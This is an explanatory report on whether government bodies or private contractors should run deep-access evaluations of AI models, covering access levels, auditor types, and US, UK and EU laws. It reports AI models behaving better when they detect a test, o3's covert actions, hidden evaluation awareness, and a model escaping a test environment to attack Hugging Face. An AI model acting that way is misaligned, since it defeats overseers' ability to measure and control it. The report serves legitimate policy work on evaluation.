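# Whether government bodies or private contractors should perform deep-access evaluations of AI models

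## What deep-access evaluation is and who carries it out

A deep-access evaluation is a test of an AI model that requires more than sending the model prompts and reading its replies. The evaluator may need to see the model's internal workings, run a version without its safeguards, or read confidential documents from the developer (the company that trains and releases the model). Developers and governments rely on outside evaluations when they judge whether a model is safe to release, and a test limited to prompts and replies can miss the abilities that worry them.

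Government staff, private evaluators whom government oversees, or contractors whom government appoints and pays could carry out deep-access evaluations. Whoever does this work will hold material that could cause harm if it leaked, and will need scarce skills and a good deal of computing power. Their conclusions will matter financially to the developer and perhaps politically to the government of the day.

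### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI and added their own category, outside-the-box access.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Even this access is useful before release, because a team can ask the model several hundred questions about pathogens or hacking, or try by hand to get around its refusals, while the developer can still withhold the model. An evaluator without early access can run the same tests only once the public also has the model.

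Gray-box access adds some internal information or special versions of the model. Examples are the chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers, which developers often hide) and a "helpful-only" variant that the developer has not trained to refuse. If the ordinary model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous microbe, a black-box tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Asking the helpful-only variant the same question largely resolves this uncertainty.

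With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), observe its internal activity as it runs, and modify it freely. The evaluator can then find the pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test, suppress it, and run the test again, which isn't possible with gray-box tools.

Outside-the-box access is access to the company's documents, code, training data, staff and internal test results. A high score means little if the test questions were in the training data. An evaluator who can search that data can check whether they were, which could not be determined from the weights.

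An evaluator can have deep access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, copying is the only thing white-box access allows that this arrangement does not.

Authors draw the boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to raw chains of thought and helpful-only variants (models without safeguards) as black-box, because the evaluator still only prompts the model and reads its output. It puts fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator chooses) in the gray category, while Casper and colleagues call it white-box. For deciding who should hold the access, helpful-only variants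 belong in the gray category too, because ordinary customers cannot get them and a malicious evaluator could misuse them.

### Levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to fill this gap. It separates three things that a phrase like "full access" conflates: access to the model, information about it, and time. It uses these to define three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one below.

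| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, raw chain of thought, helpful-only variants, versions saved during training, safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, the company's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
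| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective, and direct inspection of the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

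Gradients, in the last row, measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the model's output. The match with the Code's three standards is the authors' own interpretation, and they expect it to shift as practice changes.

An evaluator with more of one resource, such as access, can sometimes manage with less of another, such as time. Word probabilities carry more information than sampled replies, so an evaluator who can see them needs fewer runs to reach the same statistical confidence. But a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set.

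In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues surveyed the access that outside evaluators actually had and found it well short of the top level. Outside evaluators had been given about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No developer appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The survey used only public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2 access, with safeguards such as nondisclosure agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers.

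### Why evaluators want more than prompts

When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied on black-box access and a little documentation. They saw several weaknesses in this. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors. Testers also cannot separate the model from the filters around it by prompting alone, so a refusal may come from a component that someone could later remove. And a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

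White-box tools address some of this directly. With gradients, a search program can calculate which change to a prompt pushes the model toward a harmful answer, while a human tester would have to guess. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these claims comes mostly from models whose weights are public. It is reasonable to expect closed models to behave similarly, but outside evaluators had not had the chance to check.

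By 2026, evaluation awareness had become a further and stronger reason for deep access. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each, and it is the subject of Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organization AVERI. Developers themselves have reported that models including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark speculate in their chains of thought that they are in a test.

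Such remarks can affect how a model behaves. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then took covert actions. Removing the passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the model behaved better when it thought it was in a test. Evaluators should worry most about this kind of error, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

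Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only what the model writes down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model was aware it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The model stated this awareness in 0.8% of cases. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behavior increased somewhat.

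Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's raw chains of thought, its internal activity, and variants with reduced safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune the model. It also says they should be able to reduce the model's awareness that it is being evaluated if the developer's own testers can. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to internal testers' unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

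Apollo Research is an evaluator arguing that evaluators should get more access, so its argument calls for some caution. Its figures support part of that argument better than the rest. The o3 experiment most directly supports gray-box access, because it required the ability to edit the model's reasoning but not access to the weights. The Mythos Preview measurements did require access to the model's internals, but they come from Anthropic's examination of its own model. An outside evaluator without equivalent access would have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result.

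### The case for starting with black-box access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask how little access an auditor needs. An auditor might ask for the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, or the finished model. Only the finished model gives firm evidence about the system that people will use, because many different models are compatible with the same data, procedure or architecture.

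Black-box access is the weakest form of access to that finished model, and they consider it the necessary minimum. Black-box testing exposes few trade secrets, works on any architecture, and costs little enough for an auditor to repeat often. They compare it to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component.

Any deeper access needs its own justification, and Cen and Alur propose finding it by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with a rule, and sets a tolerable rate of wrong verdicts. Working out what evidence could overturn the presumption is then a technical exercise, and the auditor requests the further access needed to get that evidence. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits have blind spots. Prompting a model can't show, for example, what its developer intended or whether the developer's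 staff followed good practice.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to an AI system's behavior in practice, whereas a company's human recruiters could misreport their preferences to an auditor. That is plausible for the résumé-screening tools in their case study, a New York City law on automated hiring, but not for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. When the question is whether a model deceives, their own method therefore points toward deeper access, because black-box evidence can no longer overturn the presumption of good behavior. Prompts may still be enough to check a hiring tool for bias.

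### Developing, collecting, judging

An evaluation has three steps, which different bodies can carry out: developing the test, running it on the model to collect evidence, and judging what the evidence means, for instance whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. Cen and Alur similarly treat gathering evidence and interpreting it as separate problems, though they set aside the choice of what to measure.

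Deep access matters most at the collecting step. Developing tests often doesn't require it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI, a private company, worked with the US government's testing unit to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the government can use as one more tool for assessing risk. Judging may require only the results and enough detail to trust them.

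Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to combining the steps in this way, because the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. A proposal to assign "evaluation" to government or to contractors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which step it means.

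### Who evaluates now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and filter scores. UK AISI has sometimes had little time to test a model, such as less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

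The American counterpart is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. It has since lost its director and stopped publishing safety reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish-language Associated Press story.

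The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and adds that some of the requests concerned independent external evaluations. Such a request is a preliminary step and does not involve testing a model.

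The two private evaluators mentioned most often are METR and Apollo Research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has had access to raw chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues note that in one case it also obtained OpenAI's assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Apollo Research specializes in testing models for deception and says it works with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests. Its project on o3 shows that developers sometimes let an outside partner intervene in a model's reasoning.

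### What the law can compel

Most of this access is voluntary. METR and Apollo Research test what developers agree to show them, and UK AISI also works by agreement. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a framework under which developers may give the federal government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the likely gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the window may be too short to find the risks.

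The EU can compel developers to give access to their models. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. A developer that refuses access faces fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to source code, weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. On paper, this is more access than Charnock and colleagues found any outside evaluator receiving on a closed model.

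The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts to evaluate on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, it must consider shared ownership, contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's security arrangements. The developer may object to the choice. A private evaluator can benefit from the Commission's power to compel access only when working for the Commission.

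There are three positions on who should carry out deep-access evaluations. The first is that government staff should do the work themselves, because a public body can compel access, protect secrets and do without developers' money. The second is that private evaluators should do it under government oversight, because they have the skills and can adapt faster than an agency. The third is that government, or a neutral body under it, should choose and pay private contractors, so that the expertise comes from outside the state and developers do not select their own examiners.

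## The case for government evaluators

The most developed argument for having government staff test AI models draws on how governments already check other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to company accounts, to find out which conditions are associated with public or private inspectors. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in gray-box and white-box tests of advanced AI, while a private market under public supervision could do most of the other work. The paper uses "audit" broadly, to cover both tests of models and checks on a company's paperwork and security.

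American legislators and British campaigners have since made other arguments for government evaluators, mainly that only a government can force a developer to grant deep access to its models.

### Four types of auditor

Stein and colleagues sort auditors by who chooses and pays them. A public body audits with its own staff. A publicly appointed auditor is a private firm, university or nonprofit that the government picks. Other auditors are private firms that the audited company picks and pays, and internal auditors are the company's own employees.

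A public body is not chosen or paid by the developer, so it has no commercial reason to please the developer. It can also insist on seeing evidence, and it is a more legitimate holder of material that bears on national security. But it cannot expand quickly when demand jumps, and it may lack rare technical skills. Private auditors appointed by the government offer a wider range of skills and have a reason to do good work because they want to be reappointed. However, tendering is slow, and without the state's authority, the auditors may see less evidence.

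Firms that the developer selects can grow fastest. They also have a reason to be lenient, because they may lose the next contract if they write a harsh report. Internal auditors know the product best and can usually see everything, but they share the company's interest in releasing it.

These are idealized types, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Politicians can pressure a public body, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a conflict of interest too. Many appointed auditors are not fully independent, for example because they also sell consulting services.

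### Criticality and the three-step logic

Which auditor is best depends on how critical the audit is. Criticality has four components:

- Risk uncertainty is how poorly people understand and can measure the dangers.
- Harm to third parties is the damage a failure would do to people outside the company and its customers.
- Verification cost is the effort needed to establish whether the company's claims are true.
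- Information sensitivity is the harm that could follow if someone misused what the auditor learned.

When the stakes are high, a wrong verdict is worse than a slow one, so independence matters more than efficiency. The cheaper and faster auditor is usually the better choice for low-stakes evaluations.

Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding who should conduct an audit. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, they argue that only a public body or a publicly appointed auditor should conduct it. They would let a developer choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardized.

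The next step is to assess efficiency by asking who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. The number of audits matters a great deal. A regulator can't itself test every model of radio transmitter on sale, so private bodies do it. The last step is to choose the auditor that has the qualities identified in the first two steps.

A gray-box test might check whether a model without safeguards can help someone make a pathogen. Experts disagree about the size of the danger, and the victims would be members of the public. The test needs biologists and machine-learning engineers working largely by hand, and a transcript of a successful attempt could itself help an attacker. The test is critical on all four counts, which rules out an auditor chosen by the developer. A public body's slowness is also easier to tolerate because few companies can afford to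 train a leading model, so there are few models to test.

A black-box benchmark may involve little sensitive information, as when software sends the model a set of multiple-choice questions and marks the answers. Governance audits, which examine how a company manages risk, and most security audits can borrow mature methods from other industries, although some security audits would uncover information that could harm the public if it got out. Stein and colleagues would leave this work to private auditors, with the government accrediting them and penalizing poor quality.

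The recommendation for direct government involvement covers only deep-access tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, need gray-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Under this proposal, an integrated team of officials, appointed experts and senior representatives of the developer might do the testing. Including the developer would help the team understand the model, but it is hard to reconcile with an argument that puts independence first.

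Stein and colleagues also argue that governments should do some of the testing themselves because they learn from it. Companies and auditors with inside knowledge do not always share it, and the paper cites oil companies' research on climate change and the conduct of Enron's auditors as examples. In aviation, medical devices and other fields, regulators with continued access to information learned enough to write better standards, and private auditors later took over some of the work. By this reasoning, heavy public involvement in AI testing might last only until the tests become routine.

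### Scoring nine industries

Eight of the nine regimes are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each regime on seven factors: market concentration, the rarity of the skills an audit requires, public attention to the industry's risks, and the four components of criticality.

They could not measure most of these directly, so they used proxies. They based verification cost on how invasive the test procedure is, from a check of the logic on paper to an experiment in real conditions. They based information sensitivity on the strictest government rule on who may see information about the product, risk uncertainty on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft, and harm to third parties on the UK's National Risk Register. They used salaries as the proxy for rare skills, Google News results for public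 attention, and an index of firms' market shares for concentration.

A low rating scores 1, a medium rating 2 and a high rating 3. A separate ranking orders the regimes by how much of the work the public body does in developing an audit, collecting evidence and judging it. The table follows that ranking, with AI added at the end.

| Regime | Steps the public body takes part in | Risk uncertainty | Harm to third parties | Verification cost | Information sensitivity | Published average, all factors |
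|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | All three | Medium | High | Medium | High | 2.66 |
| Aircraft airworthiness | All three | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.43 |
| Medical software | All three | Medium | High | High | Low | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | All three | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | 2.00 |
| Defense contractor cybersecurity | Two | Low | Medium | Low | High | 1.86 |
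| Power grid cybersecurity | Developing only | Low | High | Low | High | 1.86 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Developing only | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.43 |
| Company annual reports | Developing only | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.43 |
| Credit ratings of securities | Developing only | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | 1.50 |
| Advanced AI | Unsettled | High, perhaps medium | Low or high | Medium, perhaps high | Low, perhaps high | 1.70 to 2.86 |

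Aviation has three high ratings and four medium ones, so its average is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 7 = 17/7, or 2.43. Nuclear cybersecurity has four high ratings and three medium ones, which should give 18/7, or 2.57. The published 2.66 comes from leaving out one medium rating and dividing 16 by 6. Correcting the error does not change the order, with nuclear cybersecurity still first.

Most of the ratings for AI give two options. Choosing the lower option each time gives five mediums and two lows, for an average of 12/7, or about 1.71. Choosing the higher gives six highs and one medium, for an average of 20/7, or about 2.86. The lower average would place AI below power grid cybersecurity, where the public body only helps to write the standards, and the higher would place it above nuclear power. Taking the rating that Stein and colleagues list first for each factor gives an average of 2.14 if harm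 to third parties is rated low, or 2.43, the same as aviation's, if it is rated high.

### How much the scores support

Across the nine cases, higher averages go with more public involvement in auditing. But Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well any regime works or establish causation, so their comparison could not show whether public inspection had worked badly in one of these industries. They assume, following the economist Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organizations, that oversight is effective when the auditor's qualities suit the conditions of the industry. Political history also shaped these regimes.

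The components behind these averages also differ widely. Verification cost averages 2.5 in the four regimes where the public body takes part in every step, against 1.4 in the other five. Risk uncertainty averages 2.0 against 1.2. Information sensitivity is slightly lower in the first group, at 2.25 against 2.6. For example, a public regulator audits medical software, which rates low on information sensitivity, while private bodies test radio devices, which rate high.

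Harm to third parties scores 2.25 against 1.6, but part of that gap comes from an inconsistency in the appendix, which lists a "limited" impact and a probability of 1 to 5% for both medical software and online platforms, yet rates medical software high and online platforms low. If both are rated low, the gap shrinks to 1.75 against 1.6. Nine cases can't settle much, but they give some support to the idea that costly and poorly understood checks stay with the state, and no support to the idea that sensitive information does.

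Information sensitivity is one of the three reasons Stein and colleagues give for putting public bodies in charge of deep-access tests. Their proxy rates AI "low" on information sensitivity and "medium" on verification cost, with "high" as a possibility for both. The low rating reflects the law in 2024, when few rules restricted sharing information about models, so it is a poor measure of the harm a leaked white-box result could do. It is also out of date, since some US government tests of models are now classified. These are good grounds for rejecting the low rating, but rejecting it also means trusting the proxy less for the other nine industries.

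A second gap lies between the scores and the recommendation. The recommendation treats white-box tests differently from benchmarks, but the scores are averages for whole industries and can't support that distinction. Stein and colleagues draw it in a separate table of ratings for each type of AI audit, which they assumed with some input from practitioners. Those assumptions are sensible, but they don't depend on the nine case studies, so the argument for public involvement in deep-access testing rests mostly on reasoning about AI itself.

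The argument rules out internal auditors and auditors that the developer selects, but it is not a reason to prefer officials to contractors. The conclusion refers to "public bodies and publicly-appointed specialists" together, so a firm that the government picks and pays would satisfy it.

The remaining argument is that developers should not pick their own examiners when the tests are not yet standardized and a mistake could hurt the public. Government evaluation also seems practical, because there are few leading developers and an agency could plausibly keep up with them, though Stein and colleagues think it would need hundreds of staff. Even a government that appoints outside experts needs its own staff who can tell whether the experts did the job properly.

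The case for choosing officials over appointed contractors requires an advantage that only officials have. The clearest candidate in the comparison of auditor types is access, meaning the authority to demand evidence and the clearances to see it. The case studies do not isolate this advantage, but several recent bills depend on it.

### Bills that would compel access

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is one of the most far-reaching proposals for government evaluation. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training process on request. No one could release such a system without complying, and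 the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The department would offer classified tests, using attack teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. It would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

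The bill does not require a model to pass an evaluation. A developer that gives the department what it requests could still release its model after an alarming report. The bill would mainly provide information to Congress, which fits the reasons the sponsors gave in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Hawley wanted Congress and the public to know more about the risks, and Blumenthal wanted a federal body to be "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties.

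The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give test results more force by generally making a covered model's release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the NSA access to the model before releasing it, or before releasing it again after substantial changes, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

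But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would lose its power over a model by being slow. Even so, the basic 30 days is about 21 working days, slightly longer than any outside evaluator appeared to have received when Charnock and colleagues surveyed them.

Gottheimer wants the reviews to be compulsory because of developers that have not yet caused trouble. In a June 2026 statement on the White House's voluntary scheme (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026), he credited Anthropic with working with the government after it announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but argued that the country could not trust every developer to do the same. He also said in November that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances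 to replace government reviews. The government can grant clearances, however, so private evaluators need not always lack them.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a less definite proposal, under discussion in the Senate, to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough, so even a bill that passed would be unlikely to become law.

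A House draft would keep testing voluntary. It would also write the existing federal center, CAISI (now CAISSI), into law and authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An earlier bill to create a dedicated federal testing office, summarized in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), lapsed.

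### The same argument in Britain

The UK already has the technical staff, but UK AISI lacks the legal power to make a developer cooperate. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and step in when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group complained that UK AISI can identify a risk but has no way to prevent it.

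Others want to strengthen UK AISI itself. A public petition, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, calls for the institute to have legal authority to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports similar calls and demands for licensing at an event in Parliament that September.

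The UK government has become slightly more open to legislation. In July 2025, when asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, it replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). He also said that only Britain and the United States get to see leading models before release (ITPro, *Reports*).

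Recent experience gives the voluntary system some support. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic, a foreign company, chose to grant this access although no British law required it. But a legal power to require access would matter most with a developer that preferred not to cooperate, and the Mythos case can't show what would happen then.

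### What requires officials

Only the state can grant the power to compel access, but the people who use it need not be civil servants. The European Commission, for example, can use appointed experts, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to arrange classified third-party assessments where feasible. The need for compulsion is therefore a more direct argument for a government mandate than for government staff.

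The argument from public accountability has a similar weakness. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that marking it is the job of democratic institutions. This is a good objection to developers testing themselves, but a weaker one to using a contractor who reports to a minister or to Congress. An agency is still more accountable in one way, because legislators can question its head about all the work, from the design of a test to the verdict. With a contractor, a private firm does some of that work, and officials would have to make sure the contract let them see it.

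Weapons expertise is harder to find outside government. At a Senate hearing a week after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Senator Maria Cantwell argued that federal agencies should lead the testing of frontier models. The witness Asad Ramzanali, of Vanderbilt University, gave the most practical reason in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*: the government and its national laboratories already employ biologists and nuclear weapons experts. A private evaluator can hire biologists, but nuclear weapons design is largely secret, and the people who know it mostly work for the government or its laboratories.

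Cantwell's framework of October 2026 applies this reasoning to only some tests and calls for continuous testing by both government and third parties. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide explained that tests of a model's ability to design biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a third-party tester might have the expertise to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape.

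Stein and colleagues divide the work mainly by criticality, and they treat the need for deep access as one sign of it. Tests for deception are among those that most need white-box tools, so their reasoning would assign these tests to a public body or its appointees. The aide would instead consider a third-party tester, which fits where the skills are now. But the aide's version leaves open who would choose and pay the third party, which is the question that matters under the reasoning in *Public vs Private Bodies*.

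Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that independent assurance has to start with government because no independent private market for it exists yet. Two well-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, already exist, but they rely on voluntary access and are far from forming a market that could check every leading model against a legal standard. As that market grew, ARI would let government gradually hand the work over to private assurers it had approved, while always keeping the authority to act if they failed.

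This closely resembles the pattern Stein and colleagues found in older industries, where regulators learned the work first and private auditors took on more of it later. ARI does not specify how to tell when the private market is ready. The market might never be ready, because an agency that did all the testing would leave private evaluators too little paid work to grow. A government that intended to hand over the job would probably have to start buying some evaluations from private evaluators well before it stopped doing its own.

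## The case for private evaluators under government oversight

Americans for Responsible Innovation would begin with government testing because the private market is still too small to check every leading model. Supporters of private evaluation think the law could create that market. Under their proposals, the government would decide what developers must achieve and which organizations may check them. Private evaluators would do the testing, with deep access to models and companies.

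The argument rests on how little anyone knows about testing advanced AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that AI regulators have much less to go on than drug regulators, who can draw on centuries of methods for predicting how a drug will behave in the body, or car regulators, who have long experience of accidents. Methods for regulating AI therefore need research and development. Western governments have mostly asked companies to assess their own risks and write their own plans for managing them. Hadfield and Clark would instead give outside organizations a commercial reason to invent better methods.

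### How a regulatory market would work

An earlier paper by the same two authors, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), sets out the mechanism. It has three parties: governments, private regulators, and the companies that build or deploy AI. Applied to a frontier developer, it would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes that developers must achieve. One might be a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
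2. The government licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits. Each needs a license in every jurisdiction where it wants to operate.
3. The developer buys regulatory services from one of them, so it both chooses and pays its regulator.
4. The private regulator works out how to achieve the government's outcomes and regulates the developer directly, with tools such as risk assessments, data systems or special hardware.
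5. The government checks whether each private regulator is achieving the outcomes. One that fails can lose its license, and with it the right to sell to anyone.

The government would set the standard that all private regulators must meet in achieving public goals such as safety, so they could compete on price and convenience but not on quality. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety would win customers, which is supposed to drive invention.

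Governments would find it hard to judge private regulators by their results when the disasters to be prevented are rare. A government that licensed regulators of self-driving cars could count the crashes per million miles among each regulator's clients and act on the difference. But a private regulator that was careless about biological weapons might have a perfect record until the first attack. The government would need an earlier warning, which it could get by retesting some of the models that each regulator had passed. Retesting would require deep access and skilled officials, although fewer officials than if the government did all the testing.

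### Independent verification organizations

Fathom, a US nonprofit, has turned the idea into model legislation. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state or federal government sets goals for safety and acceptable risk, then authorizes independent verification organizations (IVOs) to develop the technical criteria and certify the companies that meet them. IVOs would be independent of both industry and government. Hadfield and Clark would have governments require companies to buy regulatory services, but Fathom's scheme is voluntary, so developers need an incentive to take part.

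Developers are offered a seal of approval that customers can trust and, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, "legal clarity," which could mean several things. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hadfield and Clark's work, proposes the most generous version, in which participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. In a weaker version, a developer could only use its certificate in court to help show that it had taken reasonable care. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits only if a statute said so.

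Legal immunity would attract developers, but it would also make passing verification much more valuable to them, giving them more reason to look for a lenient verifier. It would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which now gives developers a reason to be careful. Counting verification as evidence of care seems safer because a court could still examine how good the verification was.

The Great American AI Act, a US House draft, would keep government testing voluntary but make private audits compulsory. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, state-licensed IVOs would audit large developers twice a year. The draft would shield the IVOs from liability, but not the developers they audit. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom describes as a bill to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

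Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot program for IVOs. Virginia's General Assembly has been more cautious, and its *Chapter 426* orders a study of the idea, including whether a state agency could license verifiers. There is still very little experience to show how licensed verifiers would perform.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes much more fully what private evaluators would do once they had access. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to nonpublic information. An auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR and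 Apollo Research.

They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may run a riskier version internally than the one it submitted, or change the filters or tools around a model after the audit. The public product may also be secure while the servers that hold the weights are not, and a thief could run stolen weights without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

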